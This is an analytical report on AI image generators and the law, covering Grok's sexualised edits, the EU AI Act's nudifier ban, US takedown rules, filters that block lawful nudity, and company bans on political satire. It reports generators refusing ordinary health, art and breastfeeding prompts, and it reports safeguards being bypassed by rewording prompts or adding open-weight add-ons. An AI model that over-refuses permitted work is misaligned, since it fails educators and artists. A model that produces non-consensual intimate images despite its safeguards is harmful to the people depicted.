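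The definition of "sexualised" matters more than the sampling. The group counted people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised and didn't examine the prompts, so it couldn't tell how many pictures showed real people, whether those people had agreed, or whether they were already wearing a bikini in the original. The New York Times's estimate was lower, at 1.8 million sexualised pictures of women among 4.4 million pictures posted in nine days. Euronews (2026) later wrote that Grok had generated millions of non-consensual, sexually explicit images. The two estimates support "millions" and "sexualised", but neither measured consent, and many of the pictures they counted were not explicit.

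### X's restrictions and the regulators

On 9 January 2026, X began allowing only paying subscribers to have Grok make pictures in reply to posts. The editing button and Grok's separate app remained free. The British prime minister's office complained that X had turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service. On 14 January, X announced that Grok would no longer edit real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis, even for subscribers. It also promised to block the generation of such pictures wherever they are illegal.

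Nine Reuters reporters tested the new restrictions with photographs of themselves and their colleagues, and told Grok that the person in the picture did not consent. Around the time the restrictions were announced, Grok produced sexualised pictures for 45 of 55 requests (82%). In late January it did so for 29 of 43 (67%). These were small tests of Grok's private answers, and its public posts had improved more.

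Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, Malaysia a day later and the Philippines within the same week. All three restored access by early February, after receiving promises of better safeguards. Blocking the whole service also cut off Grok's harmless uses, but it put pressure on the company within days.

The British and European investigations were slower, and none had led to a decision by the end of February. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened a case against X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act, which allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. It said it couldn't investigate pictures made in the separate Grok app, because the Act doesn't cover every chatbot. On 26 January, the European Commission began investigating whether X had assessed the risks before adding Grok's features, under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Britain's privacy regulator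 opened an investigation on 3 February.

That month it also became a crime in Britain to create an intimate image of an adult without consent. But neither this offence nor the platform laws prohibited companies from offering a system that undresses people in images.

### The two prohibitions

The EU closed this gap by amending Article 5 of its AI Act, which lists the uses of AI that the Act forbids outright. In March 2026, members of the European Parliament proposed a ban on "nudifier" systems that would exempt any system with effective safety measures, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, reached a deal in May. The final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), added two prohibitions, which have applied since 2 December 2026:

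- **Intimate material without consent.** This prohibition covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of an identifiable person engaged in sexually explicit activities, without that person's consent.
- **Child sexual abuse material.** This prohibition relies on the definition in existing EU criminal law. It includes wholly synthetic material, so the child doesn't have to be a real person, and consent is irrelevant.

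The European Parliament's *AI Act* quotes Michael McNamara, one of the members who steered the law through Parliament, calling it an "outright ban on AI nudification apps". That description is fair for apps built to undress people, but a general-purpose generator such as Grok has something closer to a duty to take precautions.

A company that offers an AI system, which the Act calls a provider, breaks the ban if making the forbidden material is the system's intended purpose. It also breaks the ban if all of the following are true:

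1. The system's design, training or features make the material a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result.
2. Users can get that result without significant technical modification.
3. The provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent it and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

If the ban had applied in January 2026, Grok would probably have met the first two conditions for at least some nudity. xAI had offered a "spicy" mode for videos since the previous summer, and a reporter at The Verge got topless videos of Taylor Swift from it without asking for nudity. Whether Grok met the third condition would have depended on what xAI had done to prevent such pictures, and the Reuters tests suggest that its safeguards were unreliable.

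A deployer, meaning a person or organisation that uses an AI system, breaks the ban only by using the system for the purpose of making the forbidden material. A deployer who does so breaks the ban even if the system is lawful and they had to circumvent its safeguards. A studio does not break the ban by making furniture catalogues with a badly protected generator, even if a harmless prompt happens to return a nude.

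The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so the ban probably does not cover a man who uses AI at home to make a nude image of a colleague from a photograph. Whether he has committed a crime depends on national law. A 2024 directive gives EU countries until June 2027 to criminalise making such images and then sharing them publicly, but it does not require them to punish someone who keeps the image to himself.

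The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but for small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is lower (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A nudifier business with a turnover of €2 million would risk at most €140,000, while a company with a turnover of €10 billion would risk €700 million. The threat is therefore most serious for large, general-purpose companies, which have other reasons to behave well, and weakest for small businesses that specialise in nudifying images of people.

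### Where the concept ends

The European Parliament and Council explained the boundary in the law's recitals, the numbered paragraphs that come before its articles. Judges use recitals to interpret the articles, but recitals are not binding.

The ban covers only depictions of identifiable people, so a realistic nude of an invented adult is lawful. The depiction must also be realistic, but this applies to the person, not the scene. A credible face, voice or body is enough, even if the setting is absurd or the body doesn't match the real one. If the body had to match, the maker of a nudifier could argue that the picture shows nobody's real body, since the tool has to invent the body it draws. The ban doesn't cover cartoonish or physically impossible bodies.

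The intimate parts listed in the recitals are the genitals, the pubic area, the anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae. The word "notably" before the list suggests that it is incomplete. Partial nudity that reveals none of these parts is lawful unless the picture shows sexually explicit activity.

Consent must be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit, and must cover the particular generation or alteration. Posting a holiday photograph or having once posed nude does not count as consent to a new nude picture. With consent, a clothing app may show a customer's body and a medical program may simulate a patient's anatomy. Doctors may use such systems for diagnosis or treatment when a patient can't consent, for instance in an emergency.

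The ban also does not cover an edit to an existing intimate picture if the edit neither exposes more of the body nor changes the sexual activity shown. The table applies these rules to five pictures of adults, none of whom has agreed to the new version.

| Picture | Within the ban? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague's portrait, realistically altered to show her naked | Yes | She is identifiable, and the picture shows intimate parts |
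| The same colleague in an opaque bikini that covers all the listed parts, standing on a beach | No | The picture shows neither intimate parts nor sexual activity |
| A realistic naked prime minister walking on the Moon, made as satire | Yes | An absurd setting doesn't make the body unrealistic, and satire has no exemption |
| A crude cartoon of the same prime minister naked | No | The depiction is not realistic |
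| An actor's existing nude photograph with a brighter background | No | The edit doesn't increase exposure |

Bikini pictures made Grok notorious, but the EU ban does not cover those in which the bikini is opaque. A transparent bikini could fall within the ban because it might reveal the listed body parts. X's rule of 14 January covered bikinis, so on this point the company promised more than the EU later required. The ban's narrower scope protects swimwear advertisements and clothing apps, but a woman whom strangers have depicted in an opaque bikini must rely on privacy law or the platform's rules.

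Like the NO FAKES bill, the ban makes no exception for sexually explicit satire, but a satirist in the EU can still draw a prime minister naked or make a realistic video of him clothed.

Consent is the hardest of these criteria for a machine to apply, because it isn't visible in a picture. A classifier can detect nudity and estimate how realistic a body looks, but whether the picture is lawful may depend on whether the person shown agreed to it. An engineer therefore can't erase "intimate images without consent" from a model's weights as a separate concept. A provider has to verify consent or block a wider category, such as all nudity based on an uploaded photograph. The wider block would also stop some lawful pictures.

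### Is the ban proportionate?

The legislators acknowledged that the ban interferes with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business, both of which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects. The Charter allows such interference only if it has a basis in law, leaves the essence of the right intact, and is necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim.

The European Parliament and Council said the ban aims to protect other people's rights, including dignity, private life and the rights of children. They regarded non-consensual intimate material as a form of sexual violence, directed particularly at women. They also argued that the ban is closely tailored. The rule on intimate material applies only to realistic depictions of identifiable people that increase nudity or explicitness without consent. If a system isn't meant to make forbidden material, its provider only has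 to take reasonable and adequate measures. The legislators noted that the ban is consistent with existing EU law on child abuse and violence against women.

This is a good argument about the pictures the ban covers. Hardly anyone needs a realistic nude of an unwilling person to make a political point, and the exclusions exempt most artistic nudity. The recitals explain less well why softer measures, such as quick removal after publication, would not be enough. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, says in the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* (2026) that removing content after the harm is done is "not nearly enough". Her point is persuasive for pictures that strangers can copy within minutes.

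The argument is weaker when it comes to lawful images. Companies will block some of these to be safe, because the ban, like copyright law, penalises only what they let through. Parliament and the Council also did not make providers measure how many lawful requests their safeguards reject, or give affected users a way to appeal. The tailoring in the recitals therefore narrows what companies must block without stopping them from blocking more.

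### What counts as "reasonable and adequate"

Article 5 doesn't define reasonable and adequate safeguards, so a provider could complain that it faces a fine of up to 7% of its turnover under an unclear standard. The recitals answer part of this complaint. They give examples of measures that a provider could use:

- cleaning the training data
- training the model to refuse
- filtering prompts and outputs
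- restricting use
- detecting abuse
- acting on reports

These examples cover training data, weights, filters and product rules, and the provider can choose among them. The recitals also say the ban should not stop companies from developing the technical capability to make such images. The ban therefore doesn't require anyone to erase nudity from a model.

Under the recitals, a measure must be reasonable for the specific system, and it is adequate if it matches the state of the art and demonstrably prevents the material or sufficiently reduces its likelihood. The provider must also take account of foreseeable attempts to get around the measure without significant technical modification. A company will struggle to show that its safeguards "demonstrably" work if it has tested nothing, or to call misuse unforeseeable if it ignored a widely shared trick for avoiding its filter.

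The standard therefore gives some guidance but sets no threshold. Article 5 requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, while the recitals allow a sufficient reduction. Black Forest Labs' extra training made successful attacks much rarer but did not eliminate them, and the recitals do not settle whether that would be enough. The state of the art also changes, so a filter that was adequate in December may be inadequate by the following summer.

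A fixed limit, such as one forbidden picture per thousand prompts, would also have problems. It would mean little without an agreed set of prompts, and companies could train their systems to pass that test. A flexible standard is probably better for a technology that changes this quickly, provided regulators soon publish examples of what passes and what fails.

On 2 December 2026, the day the bans took effect, the Commission published draft guidelines on how they apply. It is accepting comments until 8 January 2027, so companies have to comply for at least five weeks before the Commission can settle its interpretation. Even the final guidelines won't bind the courts, so a company that follows them could still lose a case.

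The vagueness matters less for sites whose only purpose is to undress people in pictures. These sites break the ban unless the person pictured consents, and the recitals call for a reliable way to collect and demonstrate that consent. A checkbox where the uploader declares that the person pictured has agreed is plainly not reliable.

### The first day of the ban

When the ban began, the largest nudifier sites appeared to rely mainly on checkboxes and pop-up warnings as precautions. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found that nine of the ten most-visited sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy that morning. The sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Koever, 2026) reports that users of nudifier services open to Germans may need only an email address to get their first few pictures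 free.

To avoid undressing a real person, Mantzarlis tested ten sites with a realistic AI-generated portrait. None rejected it because of its content, eight began undressing it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. Since the woman in the portrait didn't exist, these results were not forbidden, and the test couldn't prove that the sites would treat a real woman the same way. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators either get full access to how the sites process pictures or set up legally protected tests with donated photographs. In such a test, an inspector could upload a volunteer's photograph and see whether the site ever contacts the volunteer.

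National authorities and the European Commission's AI Office share enforcement. The AI Office is responsible for systems such as Grok, whose provider also makes the underlying model, while a national authority is usually responsible for a small site that uses another company's model. In June a national communications regulator said that the practical arrangements were not yet fully defined, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear*. Individuals and organisations can complain to the authorities or go to court, but a victim may need to work out which authority is responsible and who runs the site.

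Many operators are small and hard to find, so on 2 December the Commission also asked companies that lead users to them (Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta) how they prevent the spread of nudification apps. Mantzarlis found that the sites also depended on mainstream companies such as Cloudflare, and that Meta was running ads for the platform behind one of them. Pressure on these companies may work better than fines, because a site without search results, ads or hosting loses most of its customers wherever its owner lives.

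### Open-weight models

At least two of the sites that Mantzarlis examined sent photographs to a model labelled Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Such a site is an easier target for the ban than Alibaba, because it offers a finished system whose purpose is to undress people, while Alibaba released a general-purpose model that others can adapt.

The AI Act exempts many free and open-source systems from its other rules, but not from Article 5. Article 5 applies to AI systems, however, and a file of weights without an interface may count only as a model. A developer therefore takes a greater legal risk by publishing weights with a working image generator than by publishing the weights alone.

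Under the recitals, a developer's duty for a system within the ban depends on how it released the system. A provider that keeps control of the system by offering it through a website can monitor use and act on reports. An open-weight developer can't monitor private copies, so it can act mainly before release, by cleaning the data, training the model to refuse and testing the result. If people later find a way around these measures, the developer must take corrective steps that are reasonable for an open release, such as publishing a corrected version and warning users.

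How far this duty extends depends on what counts as a "significant technical modification". Training a model on thousands of nude photographs presumably would. Loading an add-on that somebody else trained is less clear, because it takes a few minutes and no expertise but changes how the model works. If regulators treat this as insignificant, open-weight developers will have to anticipate the add-ons that strangers build. Otherwise, a developer can comply even though anyone can undo its safeguards in an afternoon. Holding whoever publishes or sells the add-on responsible seems fairer, but many of them are anonymous.

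Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, want the ban to explicitly cover the misuse of open-weight models. They also want it to cover "gateway" sites, which put a named person's portrait or biography next to a link to a nudifier. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 members, 46 of them women, "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. Only eight had manipulated pictures still online, while 22 appeared on gateway sites. A gateway site generates no images itself, so a ban on AI systems may not apply to it, even though it presents a person as a target and links to a tool for making the images.

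### The American alternative

The United States has concentrated on publication. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including realistic AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, platforms that host users' content have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, enforces these requirements.

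Suppose a man in Ohio uses a nudifier on a colleague's photograph. The TAKE IT DOWN Act applies to him only if he publishes the picture or threatens to, and it does not apply to the company merely for offering the tool. In the EU, the company would be breaking the law by offering it. But if he posts the picture, US law sets a 48-hour deadline for removal, as British law now does, whereas Shultz and colleagues point out that EU law sets no fixed period.

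The American approach doesn't regulate the models, so it doesn't push developers to block lawful nudity, but it can lead platforms to remove lawful pictures. The criminal offence for images of adults doesn't apply if the image is a matter of public concern, but the removal procedure has no such exception. The procedure also has no counter-notice for the person who posted the picture, and it protects platforms from liability for removing lawful material in good faith. As under the NO FAKES bill, platforms have little reason to keep a disputed picture up.

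The removal procedure also requires the victim to find and report the picture, possibly on dozens of sites. The EU's ban would spare her that work if it stopped the system from making the picture. A country could adopt both measures. Even with the ban, a victim in the EU would benefit from a removal deadline, because people can keep making these pictures with models they have already downloaded.

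## Lawful nudity, birth and breastfeeding: what filters block by mistake

The EU's ban on systems that make non-consensual intimate images does not cover a nude painting of an invented adult, a diagram of a birth or a poster about breastfeeding. But the companies that run image generators block much more than the law requires, so their filters have often stopped users from making such pictures.

### The 2024 audit

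A writer for The Intercept (2023) asked two image generators for abortion pills in the style of Matisse. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 returned a message that the request might break its content policy, and Midjourney returned one that the word "abortion" was banned.

Riccio, Curto and Oliver (2024), in *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation*, tested such refusals more systematically. They wrote 161 prompts about people and subjects that attract stigma, such as illness, sex work and nudity in art. They tried them on three models from Stability AI (Stable Image Ultra, Stable Image Core and Stable Diffusion 3), on Midjourney, and on OpenAI's DALL-E 3, which they reached through Microsoft's Bing. Of the 805 attempts, 24.17% ran into some form of moderation, which the researchers sorted into six types:

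1. The service rejects the prompt and draws nothing.
2. The service draws a picture but withholds it.
3. The user gets a black screen.
4. The service asks for a more specific prompt.
5. The user gets fewer than the usual four pictures.
6. The pictures arrive blurred.

The first type was the most common, and the last four occurred only on Microsoft's service. A user who receives two pictures instead of four may not realise that a filter removed the others.

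Every model except Midjourney rejected the prompt for a breastfeeding baby. Only DALL-E 3 drew a person giving birth, and both of its pictures were wrong. Every model except Midjourney also rejected prompts for a person with anorexia, a pole dancer and an exotic dancer, yet all five models accepted prompts for an assassin, a smuggler and a mafia boss.

Any prompt containing the word "nude" failed on all five, even one for visitors looking at a nude sculpture in a museum. But Midjourney and the Stability models did produce some nudity when the researchers left the word out and asked for new versions of Botticelli's *Birth of Venus* or Michelangelo's *David*, so the filters apparently reacted more to the word than to the picture.

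The companies' published rules were a poor guide to these results. Midjourney prohibited even non-explicit nudity in its rules but blocked the fewest prompts overall. OpenAI was the only company to list health as a restricted subject, but its DALL-E 3 blocked fewer of the health prompts than Stable Diffusion 3 did.

Riccio and her colleagues chose sensitive prompts, so the 24% does not estimate how often ordinary users are refused. They also did not repeat the prompts, so a single block could have been due to chance.

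### What later tests found

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *OVERT*, measured mistaken refusals together with correct ones. They had a language model write harmless prompts that sounded risky, and then a harmful counterpart for each. These are the results for sexual content, with about 200 prompts of each kind:

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Imagen 3 (Google) | 68% | 100% |
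| FLUX1.1 Pro (Black Forest Labs), strictest setting | 62% | 99.5% |
| DALL-E 3 (OpenAI), version for developers | 34% | 98.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, with an optional filter | 7.5% | 16.5% |

Across all nine of Cheng and colleagues' categories, the models that stopped more harmful material also tended to refuse more harmless requests. But this trade-off doesn't explain all the difference between companies. Imagen refused about three more harmful prompts than DALL-E, and about 68 more harmless ones. Of the three extra harmful prompts that DALL-E accepted, only about one led to a picture that the automated judges considered harmful. The researchers credit DALL-E's better balance to a filter that uses a language model to read the prompt. As in the 2024 audit, the percentages don't describe everyday use, because the researchers kept only prompts that another model tended to refuse.

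Some models now draw medical pictures that they used to refuse. *Demographic inaccuracies and biases in the depiction of patients* (2025) had to leave out ChatGPT, Gemini and Stable Diffusion because their companies' guidelines prohibited pictures of patients. In *Introducing Artificial Intelligence into Surgical Practice for Cancer Care* (2026), ChatGPT and Gemini drew skin cancers on request. Claude and Copilot refused, citing the risk that people would diagnose themselves instead of seeing a doctor. That reason is more relevant than nudity, but it makes little sense when a surgeon is asking.

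Refusals can also be more informative than they used to be. *Evaluation of Generative Artificial Intelligence Safeguards Against the Creation of Images* (2026) records ChatGPT declining to show alcohol as safe in pregnancy, explaining why, and offering to help with a campaign for safe pregnancies instead. That answer is more useful to a health educator than a black screen.

None of these studies reused the 2024 prompts, so they don't show whether today's generators would draw a breastfeeding baby. The closest successor is an audit about menstruation (Döring, Le and Shevtsova, 2026), which collected 600 responses from 15 generators to requests for pictures for an educational brochure. Two people who coded a sample of the responses agreed every time on whether the generator had blocked the picture. Deciding which prompts a generator ought to accept is harder, and the researchers did that themselves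 by writing the prompts.

### How a detector comes to define "explicit"

A company that wants to block explicit pictures needs software to recognise them, and whatever the software flags becomes the working definition of "explicit". Researchers who erase nudity from a model also have to define it. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) used nine terms to define nudity for training. They include "bare", "exposed" and "stripped", which also appear in phrases such as "bare feet", "exposed brickwork" and "stripped furniture". Two of the nine terms refer to male genitals and none refer to female genitals.

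In the same paper, an automated judge correctly described a picture of a statue of a naked woman as a statue, but still marked it as a violation of the nudity policy. Better image recognition would not have helped, because the policy apparently made no exception for art.

Training filters work the same way, but their effects are harder to undo. For Stable Diffusion 2, released in November 2022, Stability AI used a classifier that scored every training picture from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be unsafe. Stability discarded everything above 0.1. A photograph of a woman breastfeeding that scored 0.3 would have been removed, although that score means it is probably harmless.

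The cutoff implies a judgement about which mistakes matter. If the scores are accurate probabilities, it makes sense to discard a picture with score p when

p × (harm of keeping an explicit picture) > (1 − p) × (harm of losing a harmless one)

A cutoff of 0.1 balances the two errors if keeping an explicit picture is nine times as bad as losing a harmless one. Stability may never have thought about it in these terms, but anyone who picks a cutoff is choosing such a ratio.

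Many users complained angrily that the new model drew people badly, and some called the filtering censorship. Within two weeks, Stability released version 2.1 and admitted that the filter had been too conservative and had greatly reduced the number of people in the training data. For the last part of training, the company raised the filter's cutoff to 0.98, which makes sense only if losing a harmless picture is 49 times as bad as keeping an explicit one. The boundary moved from one extreme almost to the other because customers complained about picture quality.

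A filter designed for another purpose can still affect the amount of nudity in training data. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) audited a program that scores how attractive pictures are, which developers have used to select training data. The paper warns that such programs can make pictures of women more likely to be included and that this could worsen the problem of sexualised images, but it leaves that link for future research.

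### Women's bodies and men's

*Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares how well different methods erase nudity. The researchers gave each model 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures, generated one picture per prompt, and ran the NudeNet detector on the results. The table shows how many female and male body parts it found. The female counts combine breasts and genitals, and the male counts combine bare chests and genitals.

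| Model | Female parts | Of these, genitals | Male parts | Of these, genitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, unedited | 204 | 21 | 56 | 10 |
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 15 | 1 | 13 | 5 |
| UCE | 37 | 6 | 27 | 8 |
| Concept Ablation | 7 | 1 | 19 | 10 |
| Selective Amnesia | 48 | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| Gong and colleagues' own method | 8 | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 (filtered training data) | 134 | 13 | 43 | 3 |

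Erased Stable Diffusion reduced the female count by 93% and the male count by 77%. Concept Ablation, which also retrains the model's weights, reduced them by 97% and 66%, but the detector found as many male genitals as before. Selective Amnesia was the only erasure method that removed proportionately more from men.

Gong and colleagues trace the imbalance to what the model associates with the word "nudity". When they generated 60 pictures from that word alone, the detector found 89 female body parts and one male part. Erasing "nudity" from the model therefore mostly targets female nudity.

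Every model received the same prompts, so the counts are good evidence that these methods affected women's and men's bodies differently in this experiment. They don't show how many people appeared, because one person can account for several body parts. Nor do they show whether a picture was pornographic, artistic or medical, or whether the detector was equally accurate for both sexes. Tian, Nan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* that erasing nudity can damage a model's ability to draw people, so a method could even get a low female count because the model had stopped drawing women.

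The counts also vary widely between laboratories. Using the same prompts, detector and threshold, Tian and colleagues counted 284 female and 49 male body parts for the unedited model. For Concept Ablation they counted 320 and 74, compared with 7 and 19 in the earlier study. Gong and colleagues had retrained all of the model's weights, and a difference in settings probably explains much of this gap. But the imbalance between the sexes reappeared. With Tian and colleagues' own method, NudeNet found no female breasts or genitals, but it detected male genitals ten times, three more than with the unedited model.

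Another problem is that NudeNet counts feet, bellies and armpits, none of which is on the EU's list of intimate parts. These made up 342 of the 646 body parts that Gong and colleagues counted in the unedited model's pictures. A method may therefore get the lowest total partly by removing bare bellies, which an illustrator of pregnancy needs.

### Why companies leave a wide margin

The most serious reason for blocking lawful nudity is child safety. A model that can draw naked adults and clothed children may be able to combine the two. Emad Mostaque, then the head of Stability AI, told users in 2022 that an open model could not safely include both children and nudity. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, found that children who looked between 7 and 10 were the most common age group in the AI-generated abuse images it saw in 2025 (*AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*).

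The case for cleaning training data is strongest for open-weight models, whose developers can't rely on filters once people have downloaded them. But cleaning the data may achieve less than developers hope. CISPA, a German research centre for information security, reports that a 2026 study led by Ana-Maria Cretu found that it gives only limited protection and that people can get around it. Blunt filters can also obstruct child protection. Döring and colleagues give the example of a picture for a campaign against child marriage, which a filter may mistake for a sexualised picture of a child.

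Commercial partners are another reason filters block lawful images. Apple's App Store rejects apps with overtly sexual or pornographic material. In May 2025 Civitai, a site where people share image models and add-ons, lost its card processor, which did not want to support AI-generated explicit material. These partners object mainly to pornography, not to breastfeeding. But a company that could lose its ability to take payments over one mistake has a reason to set a low threshold for blocking images, and the midwife whose poster is blocked has no comparable power over the company.

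Artists object that the filters' mistakes are not neutral. In *Un-Straightening Generative AI* (2025), queer artists who worked with GPT-4 and DALL-E 3 found that moderation suppressed depictions of women's bodies and queer sexuality. One felt that the restrictions seemed designed to exclude queer people, while others guessed that the companies had designed the rules for office use. The second explanation seems more likely, though the effect on the artists' work is the same.

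Health educators have made a similar complaint about social networks. More than 190 organisations, founders, health professionals and campaigners signed an open letter against the removal of accurate, non-sexual posts about subjects such as menstruation and menopause (Tech.eu, *Stop censoring our bodies*, 2025). In a survey of 159 organisations and individuals in the field, more than half said platforms had rejected, hidden or age-restricted their advertisements, according to heise's *Digital censorship of intimate health*. Many had begun to censor their own wording, which sometimes made it less medically accurate.

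Rewording has the same drawback with image generators. When Cheng and colleagues had a language model rephrase the harmless sexual prompts, Imagen still refused about half of them, and only 66% of the reworded prompts kept their original meaning.

Free expression groups worry about the scale of automated censorship. Paige Collings of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told The Fuller Project, a non-profit newsroom, that a censor who once had to go door to door demanding that people take down Pride flags can now program an algorithm to remove them all.

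Stock libraries and search engines offer plenty of pictures of breastfeeding, so a company can argue that a refused user has other sources. But *Representation Matters*, a study of one large commercial image bank, found that its pictures mostly show lighter-skinned, able-bodied, married people feeding infants in private. A generator could easily produce the missing kinds of picture if it accepted the prompt. Refusals also don't keep bad pictures out of circulation. 404 Media's *Horrific AI-Generated Breastfeeding Images Bypass Facebook’s Moderation* describes a Facebook page full of AI-made pictures of women nursing babies, many of them deformed.

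### Settings for verified adults

Some companies have tried to block less lawful material by setting different rules for adults. In October 2025 Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from that December. OpenAI postponed the change, later said it would cover text but not pictures, and by March 2026 had reportedly shelved it indefinitely.

xAI's Grok has gone further with pictures. In January 2026 Elon Musk said that, with its adult setting on, Grok was supposed to allow upper-body nudity of imaginary adults, as in American films rated R, and that the standard would vary by region. The product did not keep to that limit. That month AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reported that Grok's website and app could produce full nudity and sexual acts.

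Civitai lets users choose how explicit the pictures they see can be. It blocked British visitors in July 2025, when the Online Safety Act began to require strong age checks for pornography, saying it couldn't afford to comply. Users also have to trust the company that checks their age with an identity document or face scan, and with a record of what they wanted to see.

An adult setting with an age check is reasonable for people who want erotica, and perhaps for painters of nudes, but it is poorly suited to health education. A 15-year-old who wants to understand menstruation would fail the check, and a midwife would have to prove her age to generate a picture of breastfeeding. A separate rule allowing users of any age to generate medical and educational pictures would serve them better, but only if the filter can recognise such pictures.

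## Politicians and satire: company bans and American courts

Americans may legally mock any head of state, but several American companies have blocked their image generators from producing such satire. The companies have often changed these rules, sometimes without telling users.

### Midjourney avoids "drama"

In 2022 Midjourney blocked images of the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. Users could still generate images of Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin, and Xi was the only world leader whose likeness the company banned, according to PetaPixel's *Midjourney Bans AI Images of Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2023). The founder, David Holz, said on the chat service Discord that he wanted to "minimize drama". He said that political satire was "pretty not-okay" in China and could at some point endanger people there who used the service. He thought their ability to use the technology mattered more than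 other people's ability to make satire. Fox News reported that he blocked Xi only after users abused the tool.

Chinese developers must follow state rules on political content, but Holz did not cite an order from Beijing. His concern for Chinese users was a serious reason for the block, but it also applied to people in countries where mocking Xi is legal and safe.

Many people learned of the block only when the Washington Post reported Holz's comments in 2023. According to Techdirt, he would not publish the full list of restricted terms, which also included "Afghanistan". Later that year the writer Tim Boucher found that Midjourney also rejected a prompt for Biden in a hospital gown, and he could find no explanation from the company.

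In March 2024 Holz told several hundred users at an online event that Midjourney would block pictures of Biden and Donald Trump, the two main candidates for president. A week earlier, the Center for Countering Digital Hate had reported that Midjourney produced misleading election pictures in 65% of the Center's tests, more than any of the three other generators tested. Holz said that he didn't care much about political speech and that it wasn't Midjourney's purpose.

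The Associated Press then asked Midjourney for an image of Trump and Biden shaking hands at the beach. It received a "banned prompt" warning, and an abuse alert when it tried again. PetaPixel's *Midjourney Bans AI Images of Trump and Biden Ahead of Election* (2024) describes the same result for "the 45th President" and "the 46th President" holding hands, so leaving out the names did not get around the block. Users could tell that a rule had stopped them, but anyone who had missed the event had trouble finding out which rule. When Riccio and colleagues compared five companies' guidelines in mid-2024, Midjourney's did not list politics or deception as forbidden subjects.

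### OpenAI's opt-out for public figures

OpenAI's DALL-E 3 declined requests for public figures by name. OpenAI said that in the month before the November 2024 election, ChatGPT refused about 250,000 requests for pictures of Trump, Biden, Kamala Harris, J.D. Vance and Tim Walz. The figure does not measure how many of those requests were meant to deceive anybody.

OpenAI reversed the rule in March 2025, when it released GPT-4o's image generator. ChatGPT could now draw adult public figures, though they could ask OpenAI to exclude them. Joanne Jang, who led the company's work on model behaviour, wrote that OpenAI did not want to decide who was important enough to deserve special protection. She also acknowledged that news, satire and the interests of the person depicted can be hard to separate.

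OpenAI announced this change and gave a better reason than Holz had. But an opt-out works badly when applied to politicians, because it lets the target of a joke decide whether people can make it. A senator could opt out as easily as a singer. Unless OpenAI publishes the names of people who opt out, users whose prompts fail can't tell whether a politician has done so.

The rules still differed between companies in 2026. Google's policy of December 2024 forbade impersonating someone to deceive, with possible exceptions for educational and artistic work. Both this policy and OpenAI's ban on political deepfakes are meant to distinguish deception from other uses. Adobe avoided having to make that distinction by leaving famous people out of Firefly. OpenAI took a similar approach with Sora, which required living public figures to opt in before they could be depicted, until the app closed.

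Filters on names can also block the wrong politicians. 404 Media's *Et Tu, Bing?* reported that Microsoft's image generator refused "Julius Caesar" and "Marcus Aurelius" but accepted "Caesar" and "Aurelius" on their own.

### AI ads in the 2026 midterms

American campaigns widely used realistic AI-generated pictures of their opponents in the November 2026 elections. In an ad by the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee, a computer-generated James Talarico, the Democratic candidate in Texas, read out social media posts the real Talarico had written years earlier. The words "AI-generated" appeared in small type in a corner, according to The Express Tribune (2026). Talarico's opponent, Ken Paxton, ran an ad in which a fake Talarico wrote in a Bible with a crayon and delivered an invented monologue on God and gender.

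The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, counted ads that campaigns had made at least partly with AI:

| Count up to | Ads | Spending | Ads without an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May 2026 | 33 | $19.7 million | – |
| Early September 2026 | 164 | Just under $80 million | 69% |
| 11 October 2026 | 220 | More than $137 million | More than 70% |

The group had found less than $50,000 of such spending in the 2024 campaigns, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026). Republican campaigns and committees accounted for 81% of the ads and 88% of the money in the October count. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) gives a total of $187 million for the whole midterm campaign, citing the journalism organisation Poynter.

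These sums cover the cost of showing the ads, not of making them with AI. By late May, the known AI ads accounted for roughly 1% of all ad spending on races for Congress and governor, which Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) put at just under $2 billion.

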